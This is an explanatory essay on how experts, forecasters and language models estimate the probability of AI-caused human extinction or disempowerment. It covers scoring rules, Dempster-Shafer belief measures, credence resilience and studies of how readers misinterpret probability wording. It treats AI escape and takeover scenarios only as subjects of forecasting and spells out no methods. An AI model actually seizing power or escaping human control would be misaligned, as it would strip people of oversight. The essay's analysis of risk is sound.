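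Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents involving similar drivers. Their estimates might change by about 20% depending on which drivers they include, which is good enough for insurance. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

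A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often one large enough to threaten humanity will occur. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, also notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

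A forecaster's good record on other questions does not make her probability of an unprecedented catastrophe informative. If someone who has correctly predicted many elections says that aliens will land within a year, her record is no reason to believe her.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that you can't use scores to identify forecasters who exaggerate small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability, and another who does the same but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

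These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both forecasters' scores in much the same way, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either scoring rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, so a tester who asked only about such events would need about that many. That is still a lot of questions, but a tester could use them to detect a habit of exaggerating the probabilities of ordinary rare events. The reference class objection is harder to answer, because 1,000 forecasts of other rare events would not show that anyone can estimate the probability of extinction from AI.

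Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that governments owe people an explanation for restricting their freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly. They say a forecaster's intuition can't supply that explanation, but expressing it as a percentage makes it look like the result of a reliable method. They describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that figure about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist.

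Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or take up forecasting. They acknowledge that estimates could also be too low for other reasons, but place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. A reader objected that uncertainty can support arguments for restrictions as well as against them. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase extinction risk, which is also a probability judgement with no reference class.

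### The case for stating a number anyway

Forecasters who defend these numbers point out that people who avoid them still express probabilities, but in vaguer words such as "negligible". If one person says 10% and another says one in a million, they at least know how far apart they are, and can ask what evidence would move each towards the other's estimate.

Numbers also expose contradictions that a phrase like "very unlikely" can hide. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of extinction at one in a million. She says she would raise it to one in a thousand if somebody used AI to shut down a national power grid, and she gives that attack a 1% chance. Her numbers imply that the probability of the attack happening and extinction following is 1% × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000. That is ten times her figure for extinction by any route, so she has to change at least one of the three numbers.

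Readers can also check her 1% forecast for the attack and her other forecasts of events that could lead to a catastrophe. This makes her accountable for some of her reasoning, though in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

Even very rough probabilities can be useful in conversation. *In partial defence of p(doom)* explains how its author would use the p(doom) of someone who works at a leading AI company. If it were below 1%, the author would assume that the person didn't know the arguments, and would explain them. If it were 80%, the two could go straight to discussing what to do. The author's own figure is about 80%, though the author admits to being badly calibrated on the subject. These uses don't require the number to be accurate, but they treat it only as evidence of the speaker's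 opinions, which is not enough for a government that wants to know how dangerous AI is.

### Objections from people who expect disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about extinction from AI for decades, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists his p(doom) as over 95%. But he wants people to stop exchanging such figures, and *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reasons.

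Yudkowsky first objects that the probability should be conditional on what people do. Suppose one person thinks superintelligent AI would have a 90% chance of killing everyone if it were built, but that governments have a two-thirds chance of preventing anyone from building it. Another is certain that companies will build it and thinks it has a 30% chance of killing everyone. Both have a p(doom) of 30%. The first should care most about making sure governments prevent it from being built, while the second may see more hope in technical safety research.

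An unconditional probability can also make a useful precaution look unnecessary. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that people would certainly deflect. The probability of extinction would be about 0%, but only because of the deflection. An analyst can calculate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody responds. The reader saw no equivalent calculation for AI, because people create the danger and companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

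Yudkowsky also thinks that people who give the same probability may have very different models of the world, that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that forcing intuitions into numbers can harm thinking. He compares the social role of p(doom) to that of an astrological sign. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer his figure because he wasn't confident in it and thought asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are.

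Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the least demanding policy they think would prevent extinction. This reveals more of their beliefs about causes, but several readers replied that the question doesn't specify whose policy or how small the remaining risk must be. Someone who would accept a 10% risk will name a different policy from someone who would accept 0.1%, so the answers still depend on probabilities.

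### How far the estimates differ

The 2022 tournament asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor report the following results.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

After participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too small to distinguish from zero on the graph.

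For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk from AI. The "sceptical" group put the risk by 2100 at 0.1% and the "concerned" group at 25%, a 250-fold difference.

Estimates for the near future can differ even more. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, reports that AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction within about five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in 10. One explanation is that small probabilities have no natural lower limit. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, but a forecaster has no similar knowledge to prevent an error by a factor of a million.

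titotal also describes a mistaken kind of humility. A man who knows nothing about volcanoes might put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because 1% would sound overconfident. Scientists put it at about one in 14,000, so his modest-sounding answer is about 700 times too high. This may push estimates of AI extinction up too, though nobody has a scientific figure to compare them with.

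### Different events or different beliefs

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because people use "doom" for different events. A comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)* gives a hypothetical example in which Alice puts the probability of doom at 90% and Bob puts it at 5%. Both think AI will probably take power from humanity permanently, and neither is particularly worried that it will kill everyone. Their numbers differ because only Alice counts the loss of power as doom.

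Published lists of estimates can lead readers to make the same mistake. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His figure includes harm caused by people, organisations and states, and doesn't require extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless gives "about 10-25%" as the p(doom) of several industry leaders, including Amodei. Yudkowsky's 95% appears in a list of probabilities of extinction from losing control of AI. Extinction would count as a catastrophe for Amodei, so he and Yudkowsky must disagree about how likely it is, but the difference between their percentages doesn't measure how much.

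Different definitions cannot explain the results of the 22-person study, because both groups answered the same question. Matthews (2024) explains in a Vox article that the question covered not only extinction but also an "unrecoverable collapse", in which either the human population falls below one million or world output falls below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

The two groups evidently had different beliefs. According to a later report by Andrew Lohn, the concerned participants were swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to happen slowly. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a 2025 survey by Field that also found two camps of AI experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an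 uncontrollable agent.

The form of a question can affect the reported probability more than the event or the respondent's beliefs do. In a survey of 912 US college graduates, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up with members of the same sample, researchers gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median was then one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Neither answer is obviously better. The lightning example may pull people towards tiny numbers, but asking for a percentage may discourage answers below 1%.

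AI models give much more uniform estimates than AI researchers do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put a question from a survey of AI researchers to 241 models from 33 developers. The models estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 10.0%, and 90% of their estimates were between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers in the original survey gave answers from 0% to 100%.

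This agreement doesn't amount to 241 independent opinions, because the models probably learned from much of the same text, which includes many people's estimates of this risk. Asking the models to reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened their stated uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk.

### Why bets and scores fail

As with the bet on the 1999 eclipse, nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Even someone certain that humanity will die out within 20 years should therefore be happy to sell a $1 ticket that pays $100 if it does. The ticket's market price would be close to zero whatever people believed.

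Paying the believer first avoids this problem. A sceptic could give her $100 today, and she would repay a larger sum in 20 years if humanity survived. At 5% annual interest, an ordinary loan of $100 grows to $265 in that time. If she gives extinction a 20% chance, she expects only an 80% chance of having to repay, so she would break even by repaying $332, which is 6.2% annual interest.

But this interest rate is a poor measure of small probabilities, because they barely change it. A credence of 1% would raise the break-even rate from 5% to 5.05%, and a credence of 0.1% would raise it to 5.005%. The lender's ordinary doubts about being repaid would affect the rate far more. If the event is permanent disempowerment, some people would survive to settle the bet, but they might have no money worth collecting and no court to enforce the contract.

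Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts of other events fail for human extinction, because forecasters only receive a score if humanity survives. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is *p* and reports *x*. Her Brier score is *x*² if humanity survives, so her expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*x*². For any *p* below 1, this is lowest when she reports zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters instead have an incentive to overestimate small probabilities. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty if an event happens after a forecast of 0%, so a forecaster who is unsure of a small probability has a reason to choose the top of her range. This concern applies to catastrophes that leave survivors. Nobody would be left to impose the penalty after extinction, so the incentive could affect extinction forecasts only through habits carried over from other questions.

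The 2022 tournament avoided the long wait for outcomes by rewarding participants for predicting each other's forecasts. This encourages careful answers if forecasters can predict others best by working out the truth for themselves. But a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% and expects everyone else to say 1% would score best by saying 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that future participants can now easily copy the published medians.

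### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability mixes questions that experts should answer separately. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, he suggests also asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. His method comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for combining evidence.

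He illustrates it with a six-sided die. A person has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three.

- Belief in a star is the share of faces that she knows have one, 1/6.
- Plausibility is the share that could have one, which is everything except the two blanks, or 4/6.
- Her probability might be 1/3, because one of the three faces she has seen has a star.

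Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty in a catastrophe (*C*), certainty in no catastrophe (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). For the die, where a star counts as the "catastrophe", the three numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C* and Plausibility is *C* + *I*. The probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*), which leaves ignorance out.

| [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
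|---|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% |

The second and third experts would both give a p(doom) of 25%. The second claims to know everything relevant and thinks the world is random enough for a catastrophe to happen one time in four. The third has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker could reasonably fund research after hearing from the third, but would expect to learn little from research after hearing from the second.

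Lohn also shows that the sceptical and concerned groups, with probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, could have had the same Belief. A view of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives about 0.1%, and a view of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives about 25%. The groups would then agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. The participants' reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ, but nobody asked them for the three numbers.

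A serious weakness of the probability formula is that it assumes what the expert doesn't know resembles what she does know. For the die, it assumes that one in three of the unseen faces has a star. Giving each unseen face a 50% chance of having a star would put the probability of rolling one at 42%, and using Laplace's rule of succession would put it at 37%. For the third expert in the table, the formula bases the 25% on only the 0.4% of the question she claims to know about. Lohn describes ignorance as having the effect of a 50% starting probability, but splitting her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give about 50%, not 25%.

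Lohn offers the last row, [0.25, 0, 0.75], as what some experts may mean when they say "25%". Such experts have some evidence for a catastrophe, none against it, and a lot of ignorance. The formula makes their probability 100%, and would do so even if their evidence for a catastrophe amounted to only 0.001. For someone who knows nothing, the formula divides zero by zero.

What an ignorance of 0.996 measures is also unclear. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction of the information needed for the assessment they have. The die has six faces, so someone who hasn't seen three of them lacks half the information. But nobody knows how many facts determine whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so two equally ignorant experts could easily answer 0.5 and 0.99.

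### Combining two experts

Lohn's appendix combines the estimates of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. Before combining them, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the remaining 0.85 and 0.80 are ignorance, the experts' views are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. The combined evidence fails to support a catastrophe only if neither expert's evidence supports one, so the ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 and the combined Belief is 0.32.

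If the remaining weights of 0.85 and 0.80 are evidence against a catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. They agree on a catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief of 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32.

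An analyst could also treat each expert as only 30% reliable. Multiplying the experts' certainties by 0.3 and assigning the remaining 0.7 to ignorance gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
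| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The same two opinions therefore give a Belief from 3% to 32%. Asking the experts what their remainders mean would narrow this range, which supports Lohn's case for asking additional questions. Choosing a rule is harder because it depends on whether the experts have independent evidence. Dempster's and Yager's rules assume independent evidence. Logarithmic pooling, which is related to the geometric mean of odds, is for experts who interpret the same evidence differently.

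Treating forecasts as independent when they are not can cause a very large error. Suppose ten experts have read the same articles and all give 15%. An analyst combines their forecasts with Dempster's rule, which assumes independence. If the analyst treats each expert's remaining 85% as ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. If the analyst treats it as evidence against the event, the combined Belief is about three in 100 million. Logarithmic pooling gives 15% in both cases.

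Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results when experts strongly disagree. In an example by Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100%. Yager's rule would instead assign almost all the weight to ignorance.

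Lohn accepts that the variety of rules and their odd results are an important shortcoming. He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that they might be less accurate because analysts have less practice with them. His main claim is that Belief and Plausibility help people communicate.

### Intervals of probability

Another way to express ignorance is to give a range of probabilities. The person with the die can say that the probability of a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, depending on the hidden faces. Here the ends of the range equal Belief and Plausibility, but Lohn warns that they can differ once an analyst combines conflicting evidence.

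The interval reflects the missing information, but it may be too wide to learn from. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and allows every possible opinion about it, so her interval for heads on the next toss runs from 0% to 100%. Ten heads in a row barely narrow it, because one allowed opinion was near-certainty that the coin favours tails, and ten tosses hardly change that opinion. To learn anything, she has to exclude opinions this firm at the start. If she allows only opinions with the weight of two earlier tosses, ten heads narrow the interval to between 83% and 100%. The two-toss limit is also an assumption, and nobody knows what the right limit would be for AI extinction.

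Intervals can also lead to poor choices. Suppose a person's interval for an event is 10% to 80%. One bet wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking only if the probability is above 40%. A second bet wins $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, so it is worth taking only if the probability is below 60%. She could defend refusing either bet on its own, but if she refuses both, she gives up a guaranteed $5, because one bet would win $15 and the other would lose $10. A person with a single probability would always take at least one. Someone with an interval can avoid this loss by considering related decisions together.

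The 0.1% and 25% in the adversarial study are not an interval of this kind, because they came from different people.

### How easily a credence moves

The resilience of a credence is how little it changes in response to new evidence. Two people can both give a probability of 10%, but one might change it to 40% after next month's news while the other would hardly change it.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses coin tosses to distinguish a belief's prediction from its weight, the number of new observations it is worth. Suppose one observer has seen one head in two tosses and another has seen 20 in 40. If both started by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely, both now put the probability of heads on the next toss at 50%. If that toss lands heads, the first observer's estimate rises to 60% and the second's to 51%.

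For an ideal observer of coin tosses, weight is the amount of evidence, but this need not be true for other observers. Li and colleagues gave nine language models the results of 64 tosses. When the models were given a list of outcomes, they treated the 64 tosses as worth between 20 and 53 new observations. When they were given only the totals, the range was 9 to 151. These tests used only coins, but they suggest caution about the AI models that put existential risk at 10%, since a model's answer may not show how much evidence it has taken into account.

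Forecasters can report resilience with conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's data files for the adversarial study give the example of a forecaster called Eve. She puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 3%, and the probability that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030 at 15%. Her 3% would stay the same after such an attack, so she would learn nothing about the risk of catastrophe from the answer to the cyberattack question.

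Suppose another forecaster also says 3% but would raise it to 10% after an attack. To be coherent, he must lower it to about 1.8% if no attack occurs, because 0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 1.8% is about 3%. A government can learn from his two conditional forecasts which event to watch for and how much it should matter, whereas Eve's would lead it to look elsewhere.

Eve's steadiness doesn't prove that she has good evidence. She may consider cyberattacks irrelevant, or she may be stubborn. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others, and Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind. A resilient credence in extinction can therefore have low analytic confidence. For this reason, a forecaster should explain why the number would or wouldn't change.

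### Acting without an agreed number

Some people object that refusing to give a probability is pointless, because every policy implies one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the usual calculation of expected loss, but adds that the calculation doesn't settle what humanity's future is worth.

Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion and is considering a measure that would cut its probability by a tenth. The measure is worth $10 billion if the probability is 0.1% and $2.5 trillion if it is 25%.

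| Cost of the measure | Probability at which it breaks even | At 0.1% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.05% | Worth it | Worth it |
| $500 billion | 5% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $3 trillion | 30% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

The sceptical and concerned groups could therefore agree on the first and third measures without settling their disagreement. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that governments choose policies that work for a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. But they don't specify the range, and a policy that is good at both 0% and 1% may be inadequate at 25%.

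The objection is partly right. A government that pays for the $5 billion measure and rejects the $500 billion one is acting as if the probability were between 0.05% and 5%. It can't avoid this by saying the probability is unknown. However, its choices imply only a range, and that range depends on valuing the future at $100 trillion. At ten times that value, the same choices would imply a probability between 0.005% and 0.5%. The government may also have rejected the expensive measure for a reason unrelated to probability, such as the lack of a justification the public would accept.

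Resilience matters most when a government can wait. If its advisers put the risk at 3% but would raise it to 10% after a serious AI cyberattack, the $500 billion measure isn't worth buying today but would be after an attack. The government could spend a little now on detecting attacks and preparing the measure. If the advisers expect no useful evidence before a catastrophe, the government gains nothing by waiting and has to decide using its current range.

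## How readers understand the same statement

Government officials act on a probability as they understand it, which may not be how the forecaster meant it. Psychologists have studied such misunderstandings using rain forecasts, election polls, lotteries and intelligence reports. The participants in these experiments were not reading about AI, so applying the results to AI reports is an inference.

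### Thirty percent of what?

In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what that forecast means. They offered three answers: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow.

Meteorologists mean the last of these. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people in each European city did. The Europeans most often chose "30% of the time", and they most often rated the meteorologists' meaning the least appropriate of the three. People who think the 30% is a share of the time or the region believe that it will certainly rain and that only the duration or the place is in doubt.

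When participants explained the forecast in their own words, several in New York and Berlin said it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. Others thought the percentage referred to the amount of rain. One woman in Berlin said 30 of every 100 clouds in the sky would be black.

Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute misunderstandings of probabilities more to a missing reference class than to poor arithmetic. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a "30–50% chance" of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

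Suppose a developer's risk report gives a 10% chance that somebody will use a new AI model in a serious cyberattack within a year. A lay reader could think that attacks are certain, and that one user in ten is an attacker or one company in ten will be hit. Another could think that one in ten of the developer's experts expects an attack. Professionals can make that last mistake too. Experts once predicted what share of panelists would choose a scenario, and the Forecasting Research Institute published that share as if it were the scenario's probability.

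Seeing more percentages doesn't seem to help people understand them much. New York's media had carried rain probabilities since 1965, but Amsterdam's had carried them since 1975, and still no majority there chose the right answer. Across the whole sample, the share of their lives that people had spent with such forecasts correlated only 0.2 with choosing correctly. *How well do Germans understand weather risks* (2020) reports that, many years later, only a fifth of Germans surveyed knew what a 30% chance of rain in Berlin meant.

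The misunderstanding made little difference to what people said they would do. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% among those who understood the forecast, 54% among those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% among those who thought it referred to area. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc also cites research suggesting that non-experts can use probabilistic weather forecasts effectively. But people get daily practice with weather forecasts because they find out whether they needed an umbrella, and they get no such practice with forecasts of AI catastrophes.

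### A chance of winning and a share of the vote

Election coverage often gives two percentages for the same candidate, her expected share of the vote and her chance of winning. A small projected lead can mean a large chance of winning. If the error in a projected vote share follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, a candidate projected to get 55% has an 87% chance of getting more than half the vote.

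In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an invented Senate race. Some saw the vote share, some the chance of winning, and some both. The table gives the average answers from people who saw one of two equivalent projections.

| Projection shown | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
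| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw a forecast giving a candidate an 87% chance of winning expected a landslide, but they put the chance itself 17 points lower. Some of that doubt may have been sensible, because forecasters often underestimate polling error. In 2016, many gave Hillary Clinton more than a 90% chance of winning.

Some participants mistook the chance of winning for the vote share. Among those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it. Only 0.6% of those who saw just the vote share gave an answer that close to the equivalent chance of winning. If 8.6% also made this mistake when the chance of winning was 87%, it would explain about a third of the eight-point gap in expected votes. Many of the others must have treated a high probability as a sign of a big win.

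AI forecasts use percentages for both probabilities and scores. A journalist could easily misreport LEAP's predicted score of 14% on a programming test as a 14% chance of success. Readers can also mistake a probability for a margin of victory. A forecaster who gives an AI system a 90% chance of beating the best human programmers may expect a narrow win, while her readers expect a large one.

Westwood and colleagues also tested whether probabilities affect behavior. They gave 1,171 people $15 each to play five rounds of an election game. Voting cost $1 and made a player's team more likely to win. Each player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when a team's stated chance of winning was 20 points away from 50%, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. Players who did well on a test of numerical skill reacted much like the others.

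The game suggests that a very high or very low probability can make people feel that their actions don't matter. A reader told that AI has a 95% chance of causing a disaster, or a 1% chance, might decide in either case that supporting safety measures is pointless. That would be a mistake if the forecaster had already assumed that people would take those measures. The effect in the game was small, though, and players knew that they would soon win or lose money.

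### Exact numbers, floors and ceilings

"Two hundred people will be saved" can mean exactly 200 or at least 200. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, complains that researchers usually assume participants take such numbers as exact.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs for fighting a disease that threatened 600 people. The first would save 200 people, and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under the first program, most people chose the second. Psychologists usually treat this reversal as irrational, because the options are the same in both versions.

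"200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome only if the numbers are exact. If "200 will be saved" means at least 200, the first program is probably better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. If "400 will die" means at least 400, the program is probably worse. In a 2014 experiment with a similar problem, David Mandel found that most participants took the number to mean "at least". The wording affected their choices, but not the choices of participants who took the number as exact.

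Other experiments found that most people took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200, but thought that "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean anything from 200 to 600. Adding "certain" or "definitely" seems to encourage readers to treat a number as a minimum, but we can't assume that they generally read a plain number that way.

In an AI report, "our safeguards stop 97% of attacks" and "3% of attacks get through" describe the same result. A reader who takes both numbers as minimums will conclude from the first that at most 3% get through, and from the second that at least 3% do. The experiments used numbers of lives, so it is less clear that people would treat "a 10% chance" as a minimum. A forecaster who means "10%, and possibly much less" would still be wise to say so.

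Writers who state a limit explicitly can also influence readers by which limit they choose. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of this research, gives the example of a product that costs between $100 and $150. Saying "more than $100" suggests it is expensive, while "less than $150" suggests it is affordable. If an assessment puts a risk between 1% and 10%, a campaigner can truthfully say "more than 1%" and a company "less than 10%". An official who hears both may think the two disagree, because speakers who state opposite limits seem further apart even when their estimates are compatible.

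The choice between "more than" and "less than" can also affect how people interpret a revised estimate. People considered experts who said "more than" both times more consistent than experts who switched to "less than". An AI forecaster who first says "more than 5%" and later "less than 15%" could seem to have changed her mind, even though both statements fit an unchanged estimate of 10%.

### What people read into words

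In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) asked 149 people in the UK to translate five phrases into percentages. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, assigns each phrase an official probability range, but the participants saw only the phrases.

| Phrase | Official range | Median answer | Average answer | Lowest and highest answers |
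|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 5% | 10% | 0%, 95% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 25% | 27% | 0%, 80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 50% | 47% | 2%, 100% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 70% | 69% | 25%, 100% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | 95% | 92% | 20%, 100% |

The median answers for phrases in the middle of the scale fit the official ranges well, but participants read the extreme phrases as much less extreme than officially defined. At least half of them put "exceptionally unlikely" at 5% or more, although the official maximum is 1%. A few very high answers, such as 95%, raise the average further.

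*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern with the phrases that US intelligence agencies use. People gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the official guidelines do, and "almost certainly" a lower one. They agreed with the guidelines almost perfectly on "roughly even chance" and less well on "likely" and "unlikely". Numerical skill correlated only moderately with agreement (0.25), so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in agreement between people.

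In AI reports, misreadings of low probabilities matter most. Anthropic's assessors might mean a probability of 0.1% when they call a risk "very low". A reader who takes the phrase to mean 5% has a figure fifty times too high, while a skeptical reader could take it to mean zero.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier studies, reports that each person tends to use a word such as "likely" in much the same way each time, but different people may use it very differently. An official may therefore be quite sure what "likely" means and never notice that a colleague means something else. Some studies contradict the finding that each person's use is consistent.

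Official scales help only if readers use them. Bodenberger and Thommes cite studies by David Budescu and colleagues, who found that people come closer to the IPCC's intended meaning when the numerical range appears next to the phrase. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) based their terms on how people already interpret them, and readers understood these terms better than the official ones.

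In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) re-analysed the data from Wintle and colleagues and criticised the original measure of agreement as too harsh. With a fairer measure, they still concluded that intelligence agencies' methods do not get writers and readers to attach the same meaning to a phrase.

### Choosing after reading a word or a number

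A person who correctly translates a probability word into a number may still act differently from someone who reads the number itself. Bodenberger and Thommes tested this with lottery tickets that paid 200 pence or nothing. They told 149 people the chance of winning in words and another 51 in numbers, then asked each person the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket.

People who read "75%" asked for 154 pence on average, close to the ticket's expected value of 150. Those who read "likely" asked for 140. When the researchers compared only people who took "likely" to mean about 75% with similar people who read "75%", the gap was 23 pence. The gap for "about as likely as not" was 14 pence. The differences at the other three probability levels were not significant.

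Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to people's dislike of unknown probabilities. Someone who thinks "likely" means 75% can't be sure the writer meant 75%. An official might therefore put less value on a safeguard that is "likely" to work than on one with a 75% chance of working. The evidence isn't strong. Only 51 people saw numbers, and the simple comparison of the two groups was not significant at the usual 5% level. The participants also stood to win money, and people may behave differently when trying to avoid a disaster.

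Stating a probability as a number didn't guarantee good decisions either. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning was worth 2 pence on average, but people who read "1%" asked for 75 pence, about as much as those who read "exceptionally unlikely". Readers of a risk report could likewise treat a small probability as a much larger one, even if it is stated clearly.

### Which way a phrase points

Phrases also direct attention either to an event happening or to it not happening. Teigen (2025) describes an old experiment in which one forecaster said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20, and another said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of the participants thought the forecaster who said "not quite certain" had the higher probability in mind. Teigen then told another group that the price had reached $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. Two-thirds chose the one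 who said "possible", although most of the first group thought that forecaster had the lower probability in mind.

A journalist who judges AI forecasters by their wording could make the same mistake. Suppose one expert says a major AI-assisted attack this year is "possible" and means 20%, while another says it is "not quite certain" and means 70%. If the attack happens, the first expert will seem to have predicted it, but the second would have been much more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.09 compared with 0.64 for the first.

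OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" draws readers' attention to the capabilities. "We have not established critical cyber capabilities" could describe the same evidence but sounds more reassuring. Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible" both reassures readers and draws their attention to the risk, so a journalist who quotes only half of it can make the risk sound smaller or larger.

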